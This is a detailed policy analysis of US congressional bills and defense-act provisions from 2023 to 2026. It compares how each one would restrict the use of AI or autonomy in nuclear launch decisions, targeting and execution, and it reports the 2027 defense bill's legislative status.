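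Amodei objected that current AI was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, an objection that would weaken as the technology improved. Slotkin's office argued instead that some decisions should stay with people even if a machine could make them better. The bill's waiver is consistent with this distinction, since it depends on how well an autonomous weapon performs and does not extend to the nuclear ban.

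The nuclear clause was also politically easy to support. The Pentagon already said it kept humans in control of nuclear decisions, and the United States had made the same commitment internationally. A Republican could vote for the clause without siding with Anthropic or accusing Hegseth of planning anything dangerous. Slotkin has not publicly given this as her reason, but it would have made sense for a minority-party senator who wanted her text in the defense bill. Some Republicans were already uneasy about the administration's conduct, including Thom Tillis, a retiring senator from North Carolina, who called its treatment of Anthropic "sophomoric."

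### The Pentagon's position

Before the bill existed, the Pentagon had said that it did not intend to do the things Slotkin wanted to ban. Parnell wrote on 26 February that it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, and the senior official's statement to the Post gave a similar assurance about nuclear weapons. If those assurances were complete, the bill's main practical effect would be to make it harder for a later administration to reverse them.

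The department's assurances were incomplete. Parnell did not explain in detail what "all lawful purposes" would include. The official's nuclear assurance covered the decision to use the weapons, while Slotkin's clause covers carrying out a launch. The department could therefore keep its promise and still break the proposed law by having AI carry out a president's launch order.

### Support in Congress

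No other senator had signed on as a cosponsor when Slotkin introduced the bill on 17 March, and MeriTalk found no companion bill in the House. It is unclear whether any senators signed on later. NOTUS and Axios still described it as Slotkin's bill in June, but short news reports often leave out cosponsors. By then Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat on the same committee as Slotkin, had introduced a separate bill that would also ban using AI to launch nuclear weapons.

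## What had Congress done about AI and nuclear launch before 2026?

Other members of Congress had been trying to limit automated nuclear launch by law for almost three years when Slotkin introduced her bill. On 26 April 2023, Representatives Ted Lieu of California, Don Beyer of Virginia and Ken Buck of Colorado introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* in the House. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts introduced an almost identical Senate version on 1 May with Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders. Buck was the only Republican in the group.

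### The Markey–Lieu bill

The bill would have barred the government from spending money in any fiscal year on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system that lacked "meaningful human control", or on using such a system to "select or engage targets" for a nuclear launch.

Despite the bill's title, its operative section does not mention artificial intelligence. The sponsors instead wrote "autonomous weapons system" and took the definition from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The term means a weapon that, once a person has switched it on, can choose and attack targets by itself. A simple machine wired to fire missiles when certain sensors tripped could meet that definition even if no one would call it AI, but Slotkin's nuclear clause might not cover it.

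The definition would have stayed as it was on the day the bill became law, so the Pentagon could not have narrowed the statute later by rewriting its own directive. The Pentagon had just revised that directive in early 2023, the first change to the official language since 2012, according to DefenseScoop's *Congress wants alerts on any DOD autonomous weapons policy revamps* (2023).

"Meaningful human control" had no settled meaning, so the bill's sponsors defined it as human control of both "the selection and engagement of targets" and "the time, location, and manner of use." The bill sets no standard for how well a person must control these things, so it's unclear whether an officer who approved a computer's choice after ten seconds would have controlled it. It also doesn't require the officer to understand how the computer made that choice.

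These definitions were also hard to apply to nuclear weapons, because planners choose most of the targets in advance. Suppose a computer watched for signs of an attack and then fired missiles at targets that people had picked years earlier. It would engage those targets, but a lawyer could argue that it had not selected them and so was not an autonomous weapons system. If that argument succeeded, the bill would not have covered the kind of system that most worried its sponsors. One could answer that choosing which prepared plan to carry out counts as selecting targets. The sponsors' nonbinding "sense of Congress" would have supported this reading, since it said that "any decision to launch a nuclear weapon should not be made by artificial intelligence."

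The ban on autonomous target selection was also limited to weapons systems, and a planning program that suggests aim points to staff officers is not clearly one. The ban would have mattered more for a nuclear-armed drone or missile that could pick its own target after launch. But Slotkin's clause has no rule on targeting.

The bill would also have covered more of the government than Slotkin's. It restricted federal funds without naming a department, so it would have bound the Energy Department and the White House as well as the Pentagon.

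### The sponsors' reasons

Markey said that humans alone should have the power to "command, control, and launch nuclear weapons", in a statement quoted by Common Dreams. The bill's findings rely heavily on the law of war. They cite the Pentagon's manual on commanders' responsibility to reduce harm to civilians, and quote a 2021 report by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, which argued that robots "lack the compassion, empathy, mercy, and judgment necessary to treat humans humanely". The sponsors concluded from this that autonomous nuclear weapons without meaningful human control "cannot properly adhere to international humanitarian law".

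This is a weak argument for a rule about machines, because a warhead that destroys a city kills the same number of people whether a human or a machine orders the strike. If the harm to civilians makes the strike unlawful, it is still unlawful when a human orders it. The argument works better for the decision to launch, where a person may doubt a warning or refuse an illegal order. The findings come closer to this version when they call human control and human legal judgment essential to nuclear command.

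The sponsors also presented the bill as writing existing policy into law. They quoted the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised a human in the loop, and a February 2023 State Department declaration on military AI. They cited the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up in the 2019 defense act. The commission had recommended that the United States publicly affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons" and ask Russia and China to do the same. The recommendation quoted in the bill was for an affirmation, so the sponsors went further than the commission by proposing a ban.

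The bill never got out of committee. LegiScan's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) lists 21 Democrats and five Republicans as sponsors of the House bill and shows its last action as referral to the Armed Services and Foreign Affairs committees. BillTrack50 lists the Senate version as dead on 3 January 2025, when that Congress ended and its unpassed bills lapsed.

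### Attempts to amend the defense bills

While the bill was pending, supporters of a limit also turned to the NDAA for fiscal year 2024. In June 2023, as the House Armed Services Committee worked on the NDAA, Jeff Jackson, a North Carolina Democrat, proposed requiring a report on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The committee grouped his amendment with others to consider as a package, according to the House's 2023 list of amendments. The nuclear forces part of the version that the House passed has no section with the amendment's title, but committees often put requests for reports in the document that accompanies a bill rather than in the bill itself.

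Lieu then tried to amend the same act on the House floor. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–10* (2023) replaced the funding prohibition with a duty for the secretary of defense, who "shall ensure that meaningful human control is required to launch any nuclear weapon." On 5 July, Fox News described the amendment as bipartisan and interpreted its definition of human control as giving people the final say over targets. The definition was stricter because, like the original bill, it required human control of target selection itself.

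The amendment's new form solved the problem of targets picked in advance. Every nuclear launch would need meaningful human control, even one triggered by a simple relay, whether or not the machine had selected a target or counted as an autonomous weapons system.

On 10 July, Lieu submitted a one-sentence revision that kept the duty but removed the definition. The shorter text was probably easier for other members to accept, but it no longer mentioned targets and would have let the secretary decide how much control was meaningful. A secretary could have complied by deciding that a president's approval of a machine's recommendation was enough.

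The House passed its bill that month without Lieu's requirement. He had proposed adding it to the part of the act on nuclear forces. The 15 sections in that part included a separate budget category for NC3 and a ban on reducing the number of land-based missiles, but none addressed human control.

Lieu went back to proposing a funding restriction in September, when the House took up the defense appropriations bill. His *Amendment to H.R. 4365, as Reported* (2023) would have barred the use of the bill's funds "to launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control." He probably chose a funding restriction because House members generally may not add new policy to a spending bill, but they may limit what its money pays for. The restriction would have applied only to that bill's funds, so Congress would have had to renew it each year to keep it in force.

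The final NDAA for 2024 was much milder on autonomy. It requires the Pentagon to brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, its rule on autonomous weapons, and to explain why, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Congress would learn if the Pentagon loosened the rule, but the requirement does not stop the Pentagon from doing so.

In June 2024, Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed amending the NDAA for fiscal year 2025 with *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–36* (2024). It would have required the secretary of defense to follow the State Department's February 2023 declaration, a voluntary international standard, in every program that used AI or autonomous technology. The declaration asks states to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning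 nuclear weapons". Lynch's amendment would therefore have covered advice to the president as well as the launch. No other proposal from these years covered warning and planning as fully.

The bill that the House passed for 2025 included a "Statement of policy with respect to nuclear weapons" in its sections on nuclear forces, so the House was already using this weaker kind of provision before negotiators from the two chambers settled the final text.

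### The policy statement that became law

Congress legislated on the subject in December 2024, in section 1638 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2025, Public Law 118-159. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, published by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, names Markey, Lieu and Representative Sara Jacobs of California as the section's champions. It quotes Encode's vice president, Sunny Gandhi, as saying that there had previously been "zero laws governing AI use in nuclear weapons systems". If Gandhi was right, none of Lieu's earlier proposals had become law.

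Most of section 1638 is favorable to AI. Its heading refers to the use of AI "to support strategic deterrence", and it begins with a sense of Congress that AI could strengthen the security of communications and early warning networks. Congress also said AI could help make planning more efficient, which could reduce the risk of collateral damage, and help model how weapons work so that the government can maintain the stockpile. Congress then urged "particular care" to avoid making the country's most important strategic assets easier to compromise.

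Congress declared it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" and named three ways it might. AI could affect how weapons systems function or how crews validate communications from command authorities. It could also undermine the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

A positive action is something a person has to do before a launch can go ahead, such as turning a launch key or entering the signal for human intent that a warhead needs before it can arm. Failing to object doesn't count. The Arms Control Association draws a similar distinction between a human "in the loop", whose authorization the system needs, and a human "on the loop", who can stop an automated action but doesn't have to approve it. If a computer began a countdown and launched unless an officer canceled it, the officer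 would be on the loop, and the launch would not depend on a positive human action.

The phrase is less demanding than "meaningful human control." Two officers who turned their keys on an order drafted by AI would have taken positive actions, even if they did not know how the software had chosen the strike. The principle also concerns carrying out decisions that the president is presumed to have made, and it does not address how much a machine may influence those decisions.

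The wording weakens the statement further. Congress wrote that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions, but it did not itself require those actions. It assumed that the principle already existed in weapon design, military procedure and presidential policy. If the Pentagon dropped the principle for a reason unrelated to AI, section 1638 probably would not apply.

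A statement of policy also has very little legal force. Section 1638 gives no official a task, requires no report and withholds no money. The Pentagon could install software that weakened a safeguard without clearly breaking a law, because Congress wrote "should not" and attached no consequence. But only Congress can repeal the section, whereas a new administration can replace a posture review on its own. Senators can also quote the section to a general at a hearing, and department lawyers can cite it when they write more detailed rules.

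Section 1638 does have one advantage over Slotkin's clause, in that it depends on how the AI affects a safeguard. A program that caught forged launch orders would comply with section 1638 because it would protect the validation of communications, but Slotkin's clause might ban it.

Several descriptions of section 1638 made it sound stronger than it is. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* described it as directing that nuclear weapons remain under meaningful human control, a phrase Congress had left out. Encode claimed that it ensured human control over the final authorization of a launch, although the text deals with execution and doesn't guarantee human control. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) reported that Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping had agreed on the same policy in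 Lima that November. The two leaders had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Section 1638 covers what happens after that decision, so a country could honor one commitment and neglect the other.

### Nothing on AI in nuclear command in the 2026 act

The NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, appears to contain no new provision on AI in nuclear command. The Congressional Research Service lists none in *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen provisions on AI, and none of the five they pick out as especially important is about nuclear command.

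The nearest nuclear provision, Section 3117, is about research, not launching weapons. It allows the National Nuclear Security Administration to support national security AI projects outside the Energy Department. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 3117*, the outside project must pay the full cost, and the work must not interfere with the agency's nuclear mission.

Some of the general rules could still affect AI in the launch chain. Section 1512 requires a cybersecurity policy for all AI and machine-learning systems that the Pentagon uses, and the policy must address dangers such as poisoned training data. It would cover a program that helped assess missile warnings. Section 1061 requires the department to tell Congress within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09 and to explain why.

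The new system for assessing AI models is less likely to help. Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to develop common standards for testing and performance and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, which they worry could leave out powerful tools with few users. Software for a nuclear command post could easily fall below that threshold because few officers would ever use it, and the act would then not require the Pentagon to assess it.

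Congress did ban some military uses of AI in the same act. Section 1532 prohibits the Pentagon from using or buying AI systems from the Chinese company DeepSeek and certain other foreign sources, with case-by-case waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. That ban is based on who made the AI, and Congress had not yet passed one based on whether the AI could launch a nuclear weapon.

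### From a ban on funds to a ban on conduct

Lieu and his allies used several legal forms in 2023 and 2024, and Slotkin used a different one in 2026. The texts also differ in whom they bind and which technology they cover.

| Text | Legal form | Who is bound | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markey–Lieu bill, 2023 | Ban on funds | Any federal agency | Autonomous weapons systems without meaningful human control, for launch or targeting |
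| Lieu's NDAA amendment, 2023 | Duty | Secretary of defense | Any launch without meaningful human control |
| Lieu's spending amendment, 2023 | Ban on one bill's funds | Anyone spending that money | Any launch without meaningful human control |
| Section 1638, enacted 2024 | Statement of policy | Nobody in particular | AI that compromises nuclear safeguards |
| Slotkin's nuclear clause, 2026 | Ban on conduct | Department of Defense | AI that executes a launch or detonation |

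Congress often controls the military by banning the use of funds, and federal law has general penalties for officials who spend money without authority. But a funding ban is hard to apply to a nuclear launch, because the government bought the missiles long ago and firing one costs almost nothing extra. Lawyers would have to decide which expense broke the law, perhaps the crew's pay or the upkeep of the launch computer. Slotkin's clause avoids this question by prohibiting the use of AI itself.

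Slotkin's clause is also stricter about carrying out a launch, barring AI from executing one even if a person approves each step, while the 2023 bill allowed an autonomous system to take part as long as people controlled it. The 2023 findings described machines as lacking the qualities needed to obey the law of war, an objection that better machines might one day overcome. Senator Slotkin's office wanted certain decisions to stay with people regardless of how good the technology was.

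Slotkin's version was narrower in other ways. It dropped target selection, and its word "execution" leaves doubt about whether an AI could make the decision to launch, something the 2023 sponsors had specifically opposed in their sense of Congress. The Senate committee's text of June 2026 addressed this by prohibiting the use of AI for a "decision to initiate" a launch. Liang describes this as a move that Markey, Lieu, Beyer and Buck had sought in 2023. They did have that aim, but their bill would have limited spending on a particular kind of weapons system, while the committee's text directly prohibited using AI.

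## What happened to the prohibition in the 2027 defense bill?

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft NDAA for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June 2026, which included a ban on AI nuclear launch decisions. The committee's wording covers deciding on a launch, whereas Slotkin's clause covers carrying one out. The House passed its own version of the act in July, but the Senate failed to open debate on the committee's bill that month, and the act was still unfinished in mid-November.

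Some reports call the 2027 defense bill the 2026 defense bill. The act for fiscal year 2026 became law in December 2025 and contains no ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons.

### The bills of June 2026

Several Democrats introduced their own limits on military AI in the weeks before the committee met. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced on 2 June, repeats Slotkin's words about "the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". It would also bar the Pentagon from using AI for "the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon".

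The targeting ban would probably affect more everyday work than the launch ban. Planners regularly choose nuclear targets in peacetime, whereas the military has never launched a nuclear missile in war. Using a model to propose aim points would be unlawful even if officers reviewed every one, because the ban has no exception for human approval. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a model that only estimated how well a bunker would withstand a blast, since it would inform the selection without making it.

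Section 3 of the same bill seems to allow what this part forbids. It tells the secretary of defense to designate certain uses of AI as "high-consequence", and the first on the list is using AI to select nuclear targets or to execute a launch or detonation. Before the Pentagon could put a high-consequence system into operation, a senior official, at least an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would have to find in writing that it met conditions including realistic testing, legal review, a record of known ways the system can fail, and procedures for overriding it. The secretary would also have to notify Congress 15 days before the first deployment, or within 48 hours afterward in extraordinary circumstances.

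The bill does not explicitly reconcile the ban with the approval process. The ban should prevail because it is unconditional, while section 3 only forbids deployment without approval and does not make an approved use lawful. The approval process would then have no effect on these uses. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that Congress would not have written conditions for approving something it had prohibited. Gillibrand's staff may have wanted the approval process as a fallback in case negotiators removed the ban, though nothing in the bill confirms this.

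Approval matters more for the parts of the launch chain that Gillibrand did not ban. Her definition of a high-consequence use mentions "any use relating to nuclear command, control, and communications", so the secretary would be expected to give that designation to software that assesses missile warnings. Each approved system would need an accountable human decision-maker with suitable training, enough information to understand the system's main outputs where technically feasible, and the "practical ability" to override it. The bill would also make it Pentagon policy that AI may make recommendations but "may not substitute for accountable human judgment" in decisions on the use of force. Slotkin's bill has nothing comparable for nuclear decisions.

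Slotkin's clause might outlaw a program that catches forged launch orders. Gillibrand also addressed this problem. Her bill exempts AI used to protect weapons systems and military networks from malicious cyber activity, and that exemption would cover such a program.

Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, on 8 June. In March, Axios had described his plans as covering autonomous weapons and surveillance, but by June he had added a nuclear provision. The act's prohibited uses include "removing a human from the chain of decisionmaking" for actions critical to "informing and executing decisions by the President", and it mentions starting and ending the use of nuclear weapons.

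Schiff's text would let the Pentagon use AI to assess a warning, draft a strike plan or prepare a launch order, provided that a person remained in the process. The word "informing" covers the early stages that Slotkin left out. "Terminating" covers a decision to call off a strike, such as by recalling bombers, which none of the other texts mentions.

The prohibition also applies to the "intent, purpose, or outcome" of using AI. If the Air Force installed a program only to speed up warning assessments, and analysts stopped checking its results because it was so fast, the Air Force could break the law without meaning to. A violation would be hard to prove, because an analyst who glances at a screen and clicks is still formally part of the decision process.

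"Removing a human" is also ambiguous. If software replaced one of the two officers in a missile crew, the Air Force would have removed one human but kept another. Schiff's bill does not specify whether one person is enough. It also does not clearly apply to steps that are already automatic, such as fuzing, because no human performs them.

His bill would cover more of the government than Slotkin's. When the Pentagon shares an AI system, or analysis derived from one, with another federal department or agency, the recipient would have to follow the same prohibitions. The Energy Department would therefore have to follow them when using a shared system. It is less certain whether the president's advisers count as an agency.

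Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* the same day as Schiff's bill. Coons is the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, and Reed is the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee. In the announcement, *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), Coons criticized the Pentagon for threatening companies that "balk at demands to perform illegal acts", clearly referring to the Anthropic dispute. Reed wanted to formalize international norms for areas where full human control is essential.

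Their bill would bar the secretary of defense from using autonomy or AI "for the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon." It leaves out execution and targeting. Coons's office described the bill as preventing the use of AI for "nuclear decision making", which is a fair summary. The bill comes closer than Slotkin's clause to her office's stated goal for her bill, which was to keep the launch decision with the commander in chief.

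The remaining bill came from Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. Liang lists it among the proposals on autonomous weapons and military AI, and reports that the Senate committee adopted substantial portions of it. He does not attribute the nuclear ban to this bill.

### The Senate committee's text

The ban is in section 1647 of the committee's bill, the Senate version of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (S. 4784). Section 1647 would add the ban to title 10 of the U.S. Code, the permanent body of law on the armed forces, as section 4577, so it would not lapse at the end of the fiscal year. Section 4577 would bar the secretary of defense from using autonomy or AI for certain purposes unless another statute allows it. The first purpose listed is "the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon."

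The committee closed a small gap in Coons and Reed's text by adding "or detonation". Under their wording, a lawyer could have argued that AI was allowed to decide whether to drop a gravity bomb.

The word "autonomy", which the committee took from Coons and Reed, makes a larger difference. The bill defines it as a capability that allows a system's action to be automatic, or self-governing within set limits with minimal human oversight. A machine that ordered a launch whenever certain sensors tripped would therefore fall under the ban even if it used no machine learning. Slotkin's clause applies only to AI, so whether it would cover such a machine is open to argument.

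This broad definition covers existing warhead fuzes, which work automatically, so their legality depends on the word "decision." A fuze arguably carries out the decision the president made half an hour earlier rather than making its own. Section 1516 of the bill supports this reading because it authorizes the Air Force to buy up to 125 arming and fuzing assemblies for its land-based missiles, and Congress is unlikely to fund devices that the same bill outlaws.

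The phrase "for the decision" is less clear. It plainly bars AI from making the launch decision, but it could also bar AI from helping a person make it, because people often say they use a tool "for" a decision when it gives them information. On this broader reading, the Pentagon could not use AI to draft strike options during an attack, and perhaps could not use it to assess the attack warning either.

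The narrower reading is more convincing. Elsewhere, section 1647 refers to AI that would "support" a decision to engage a target, but the ban does not use that word, which would have covered advice. The section also makes it Pentagon policy "to maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable", with appropriate human oversight. An official trying to follow that policy would not read a short ban as covering all nuclear decision support.

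The committee's text probably allows AI software to send the order, unlock the missiles and fire them once the president has decided on a nuclear strike, because a person would have made the decision. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) was therefore too broad in reporting that the measure "essentially bans" using AI or autonomous technology to launch nuclear weapons. Slotkin's clause, by contrast, clearly forbids AI to fire the missiles.

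Launch officers' job is to carry out the president's choice, so the argument that software doing that job would be deciding to initiate a launch is weak. The argument is that officers check that an order is genuine before they turn their keys and can refuse an illegal one, so software that replaced them would have to judge whether to fire.

### The wordings compared

| Text | Who is restricted | Nuclear wording |
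|---|---|---|
| Slotkin, S. 4113 | Department of Defense | No AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon" |
| Gillibrand, S. 4656 | Department of Defense | The same ban on execution, plus a ban on AI for "the selection of targets" |
| Schiff, S. 4697 | Department of Defense, and agencies with which it shares AI | No "removing a human from the chain of decisionmaking" for critical actions |
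| Coons–Reed, S. 4707 | Secretary of defense | No autonomy or AI "for the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon" |
| Senate committee, S. 4784 | Secretary of defense | The same ban, extended to the decision to initiate a "detonation" |

The next table shows how each nuclear provision applies to each step of the launch chain. It leaves out the bills' general rules on testing and approval. "Human needed" means the Pentagon could use AI as long as a person stayed in the chain. "Strong case" and "weak case" describe how strong the argument is that the provision covers a disputed use.

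| Step | Slotkin | Gillibrand | Schiff | Coons–Reed | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning assessment | No | No | Human needed | Weak case | Weak case |
| Target selection | No | Banned | Human needed | No | No |
| Strike options | No | Banned if AI picks targets | Human needed | Weak case | Weak case |
| Decision | Weak case | Weak case | Human needed | Banned | Banned |
| Order transmission | Strong case | Strong case | Human needed | No | No |
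| Crew action | Banned | Banned | Human needed | Weak case | Weak case |
| Missile guidance | Weak case | Weak case | Weak case | No | No |
| Fuzing | Banned | Banned | Weak case | No | Weak case |

Schiff's wording covers the most steps but is the easiest to satisfy, because giving a person a very small role might be enough. Gillibrand's wording is the strictest on planning. The committee's ban and Slotkin's barely overlap, so Congress could enact both to cover the decision and its execution.

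Existing law partly fills the gap in the committee's text. The statement of policy that Congress passed for 2025 endorses positive human actions in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, but it is nonbinding. If the committee's ban became law, it would add a binding rule about the decision but not about the launch.

The general rules in section 1647 might also apply to nuclear targeting. They cover AI that helps to validate targets or work out how to strike them "in lethal targeting engagements", though choosing a nuclear target years in advance may not count as part of an "engagement". If it does, the committee would regulate the use of AI that Gillibrand wanted to ban. An under secretary or another official chosen by the secretary would have to review the software before development and again before the military fielded it, and each review would be valid for three years.

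### Limits on the committee's ban

Slotkin's nuclear clause has no exceptions, while the committee's begins with one for anything "provided in another statute". The exception changes little, because Congress can always override an older law with a newer one. It would matter mainly if a lawyer found permission for the banned use in a broadly worded statute already in force.

Subsection (j) of the new section creates a greater difficulty. It limits "the requirements of this section" to lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting, and explicitly exempts other systems. A computer that decided on a nuclear launch and passed the order to human crews might fit neither category. It would not itself be a weapon, and if planners had picked the targets beforehand, a lawyer could argue that it had not selected any. The Markey–Lieu bill of 2023 had the same problem with targets chosen in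 advance.

The second category includes AI that supports "the decision to engage a target", which the bill defines as a decision made by "a human official with weapons release authority". That would include a program that advised such an official. But the definition could exclude a program that replaced the official, which is the kind of system the ban was meant to stop, because it would not be supporting a human decision.

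A court would have good reason to reject this result. Subsection (j) limits "requirements", while the nuclear ban appears under a separate heading, "prohibitions", along with a restriction on surveillance of people in the United States. Surveillance software is rarely a lethal weapon or part of a lethal strike, so if subsection (j) limited the prohibitions too, the surveillance restriction would have almost no effect. Judges try to avoid reading a statute that way. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that subsection (j) does not apply to the prohibitions.

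The last limit is that nothing in the section should be construed as "preventing the lawful use of military capabilities and platforms", or as preventing the rapid development and deployment of AI-based systems in a national security crisis, a conflict or a war. A president deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons would almost certainly be in one of those situations.

The word "lawful" partly protects the ban, because a rule preserving lawful uses of AI does not permit a use that the ban makes unlawful. But the part about rapid development and deployment doesn't contain that word. During a crisis, the Pentagon could argue that it was free to build and install an automated launch-decision system, as long as it did not let the system decide. The system would then be ready when the pressure to use it was greatest.

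The committee also wrote that the section is "intended to be temporary in nature" until the technology matures enough to need less direct oversight. The section has no expiration date, so the ban would stay in force until Congress repealed it. But the committee treats the whole section, including the nuclear ban, as a response to immature technology. That conflicts with Slotkin's case for a nuclear ban, which did not depend on how well the technology worked. A future administration could quote the committee's sentence when asking Congress for a repeal.

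Coons and Reed's bill has neither of these limits. It also calls for "continuous and rigorous human oversight" of military AI, which the committee changed to "appropriate human oversight". The committee broadened the nuclear ban by adding detonation but weakened the rest of the section.

As in Slotkin's bill, the secretary cannot waive the nuclear ban. The committee exempted ten kinds of system, including mines, unguided munitions and systems that are not weapons, from section 1647's policy statement, human oversight duties and reviews. Those exemptions do not extend to the section's prohibitions.

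Two other sections of the bill relate to nuclear launches. Section 1511 would bar the Pentagon from lowering the alert level of land-based missiles, which would preserve the option of firing them within minutes. It forbids the department to spend money on such a change or "otherwise take any action" to make it. The AI ban prohibits conduct but does not restrict spending. Section 1649 orders a study of how AI affects the skills of military personnel, including whether they trust its output too much. It does not mention nuclear crews, but the official in charge could include them.

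The nuclear ban is in section 1647. Section 1653 is titled "Requirements for human oversight of use of force by the Department of Defense".

### Who deserves the credit?

Slotkin told NOTUS shortly before the committee met that she expected her bill to be in the base text. The base text did include a ban on the same three subjects, but according to Liang, its wording "largely tracks" the Coons–Reed bill, and the Republican majority accepted it.

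The bills support Liang's account. The committee's section has the same number in title 10 as the one Coons and Reed proposed, begins with nearly the same policy and mostly follows the same order. The phrase "decision to initiate the launch" also comes from their bill and does not appear in Slotkin's or Gillibrand's.

Coons and Reed probably borrowed from Slotkin's bill, which was almost three months older. Both bills prohibit AI in nuclear launch, domestic surveillance and lethal force without appropriate human judgment, in that order. Both surveillance clauses open with "For the monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting". Two offices are unlikely to have independently chosen the same four activities in the same order, although both could have copied an earlier document.

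The committee's addition of "detonation" may also have come from Slotkin, whose clause mentions launching and detonating, or from Gillibrand, who used the same two terms. Both senators sit on the committee. Slotkin deserves credit for putting the list of three prohibitions before the Senate, and Coons and Reed for writing the nuclear ban that the committee adopted. Reed's position as the committee's senior Democrat probably helped get the ban into the bill.

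The committee dropped "execution", the central word of Slotkin's nuclear clause, and left out Gillibrand's ban on nuclear targeting. There is no public explanation for either choice. Republicans may have found a rule about decisions easier to accept because the Pentagon had already promised that people would make those decisions, whereas a ban on AI in execution or targeting could have affected software the military might want.

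### The House bill

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version, H.R. 8800, late on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). That was four days before Coons and Reed introduced their bill, so the committee could not have copied the introduced text. The full House passed H.R. 8800 in July by 216 votes to 212.

Bloomberg Law and Liang both attribute the nuclear ban to the Senate committee, and it is not clear whether the House bill has an equivalent. If it does not, the ban would enter negotiations with only one chamber's support. House negotiators could accept it, ask for changes, trade it for something they wanted more, or propose turning it into a statement of policy like the one in the 2025 act.

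### The Senate vote and the latest status

Roger Wicker of Mississippi, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee, formally reported its bill on 15 June. The Senate must normally agree to take up a bill before it can debate amendments, and opponents can hold up that step unless 60 senators vote to limit debate. A motion to limit debate failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026).

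The vote was on the whole defense bill, which also covers matters such as shipbuilding and military housing, so it does not show how many senators support the nuclear ban. It kept senators from offering floor amendments, including any that might have restored Slotkin's wording or Gillibrand's targeting ban. John Thune, the majority leader, entered a motion to reconsider, which allows the Senate to repeat the vote. LegiScan then lists further motions to take up the bill, one of which was withdrawn. The last is dated 27 July.

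The full Senate had apparently not passed its version of the bill by 15 October 2026. On that date, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bill passed by the full House with the Senate committee's version. Cooper and Burke would presumably have used a bill passed by the full Senate if there had been one.

The newest evidence comes from the Senate's separate defense spending bill. A draft, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), has a printing date of 15 November. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, says the bill funds a 3.6 percent military pay raise "consistent with the National Defense Authorization Act of 2027 (S. 4784)". The appropriators were therefore still citing the Armed Services Committee's bill rather than a final act or a compromise between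 the chambers. The spending bill cannot replace the NDAA as the vehicle for the nuclear ban, because the ban is a rule about conduct and needs its own legal provision.

The ban could survive even if the Senate never passes S. 4784. Leaders of the two armed services committees can negotiate a compromise between the House bill and the Senate committee's draft, and both chambers can then vote on the result as a new bill. Congress has finished several recent defense acts this way. The negotiators would decide in private whether to keep the ban, and members would usually have to accept or reject the whole package. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, including Slotkin's.

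## Do existing policy and international pledges already require human control?

If Congress drops the ban or runs out of time to pass it, Pentagon policy will still require human control of a nuclear launch. That policy covers more of the launch chain than either Slotkin's clause or the Senate committee's text. It has stayed in place through one change of president, but an administration could abandon it without asking Congress.

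### The posture review and the 2024 framework

In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised to "maintain a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers the steps before the decision, such as assessing a warning and briefing the president, and "executing" covers sending the order and firing the missiles.

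The word "critical" is the weak point, because the Pentagon decides which actions it covers. Judging whether an attack is real would surely qualify, but sorting satellite data before an analyst sees it might not, even though that could determine what the analyst concludes.

In October 2024, the White House applied the same rule specifically to AI. A framework issued with President Biden's national security memorandum on AI listed uses that national security agencies had to avoid, including using AI to remove the human in the loop from those same critical actions. The ban covered more than using AI to skirt launch protocols, which is how GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* described it. An agency could follow every launch protocol and still break the rule by letting software assess a missile warning that nobody checked. Adam Schiff's HALO Act would put nearly the same wording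 into law.

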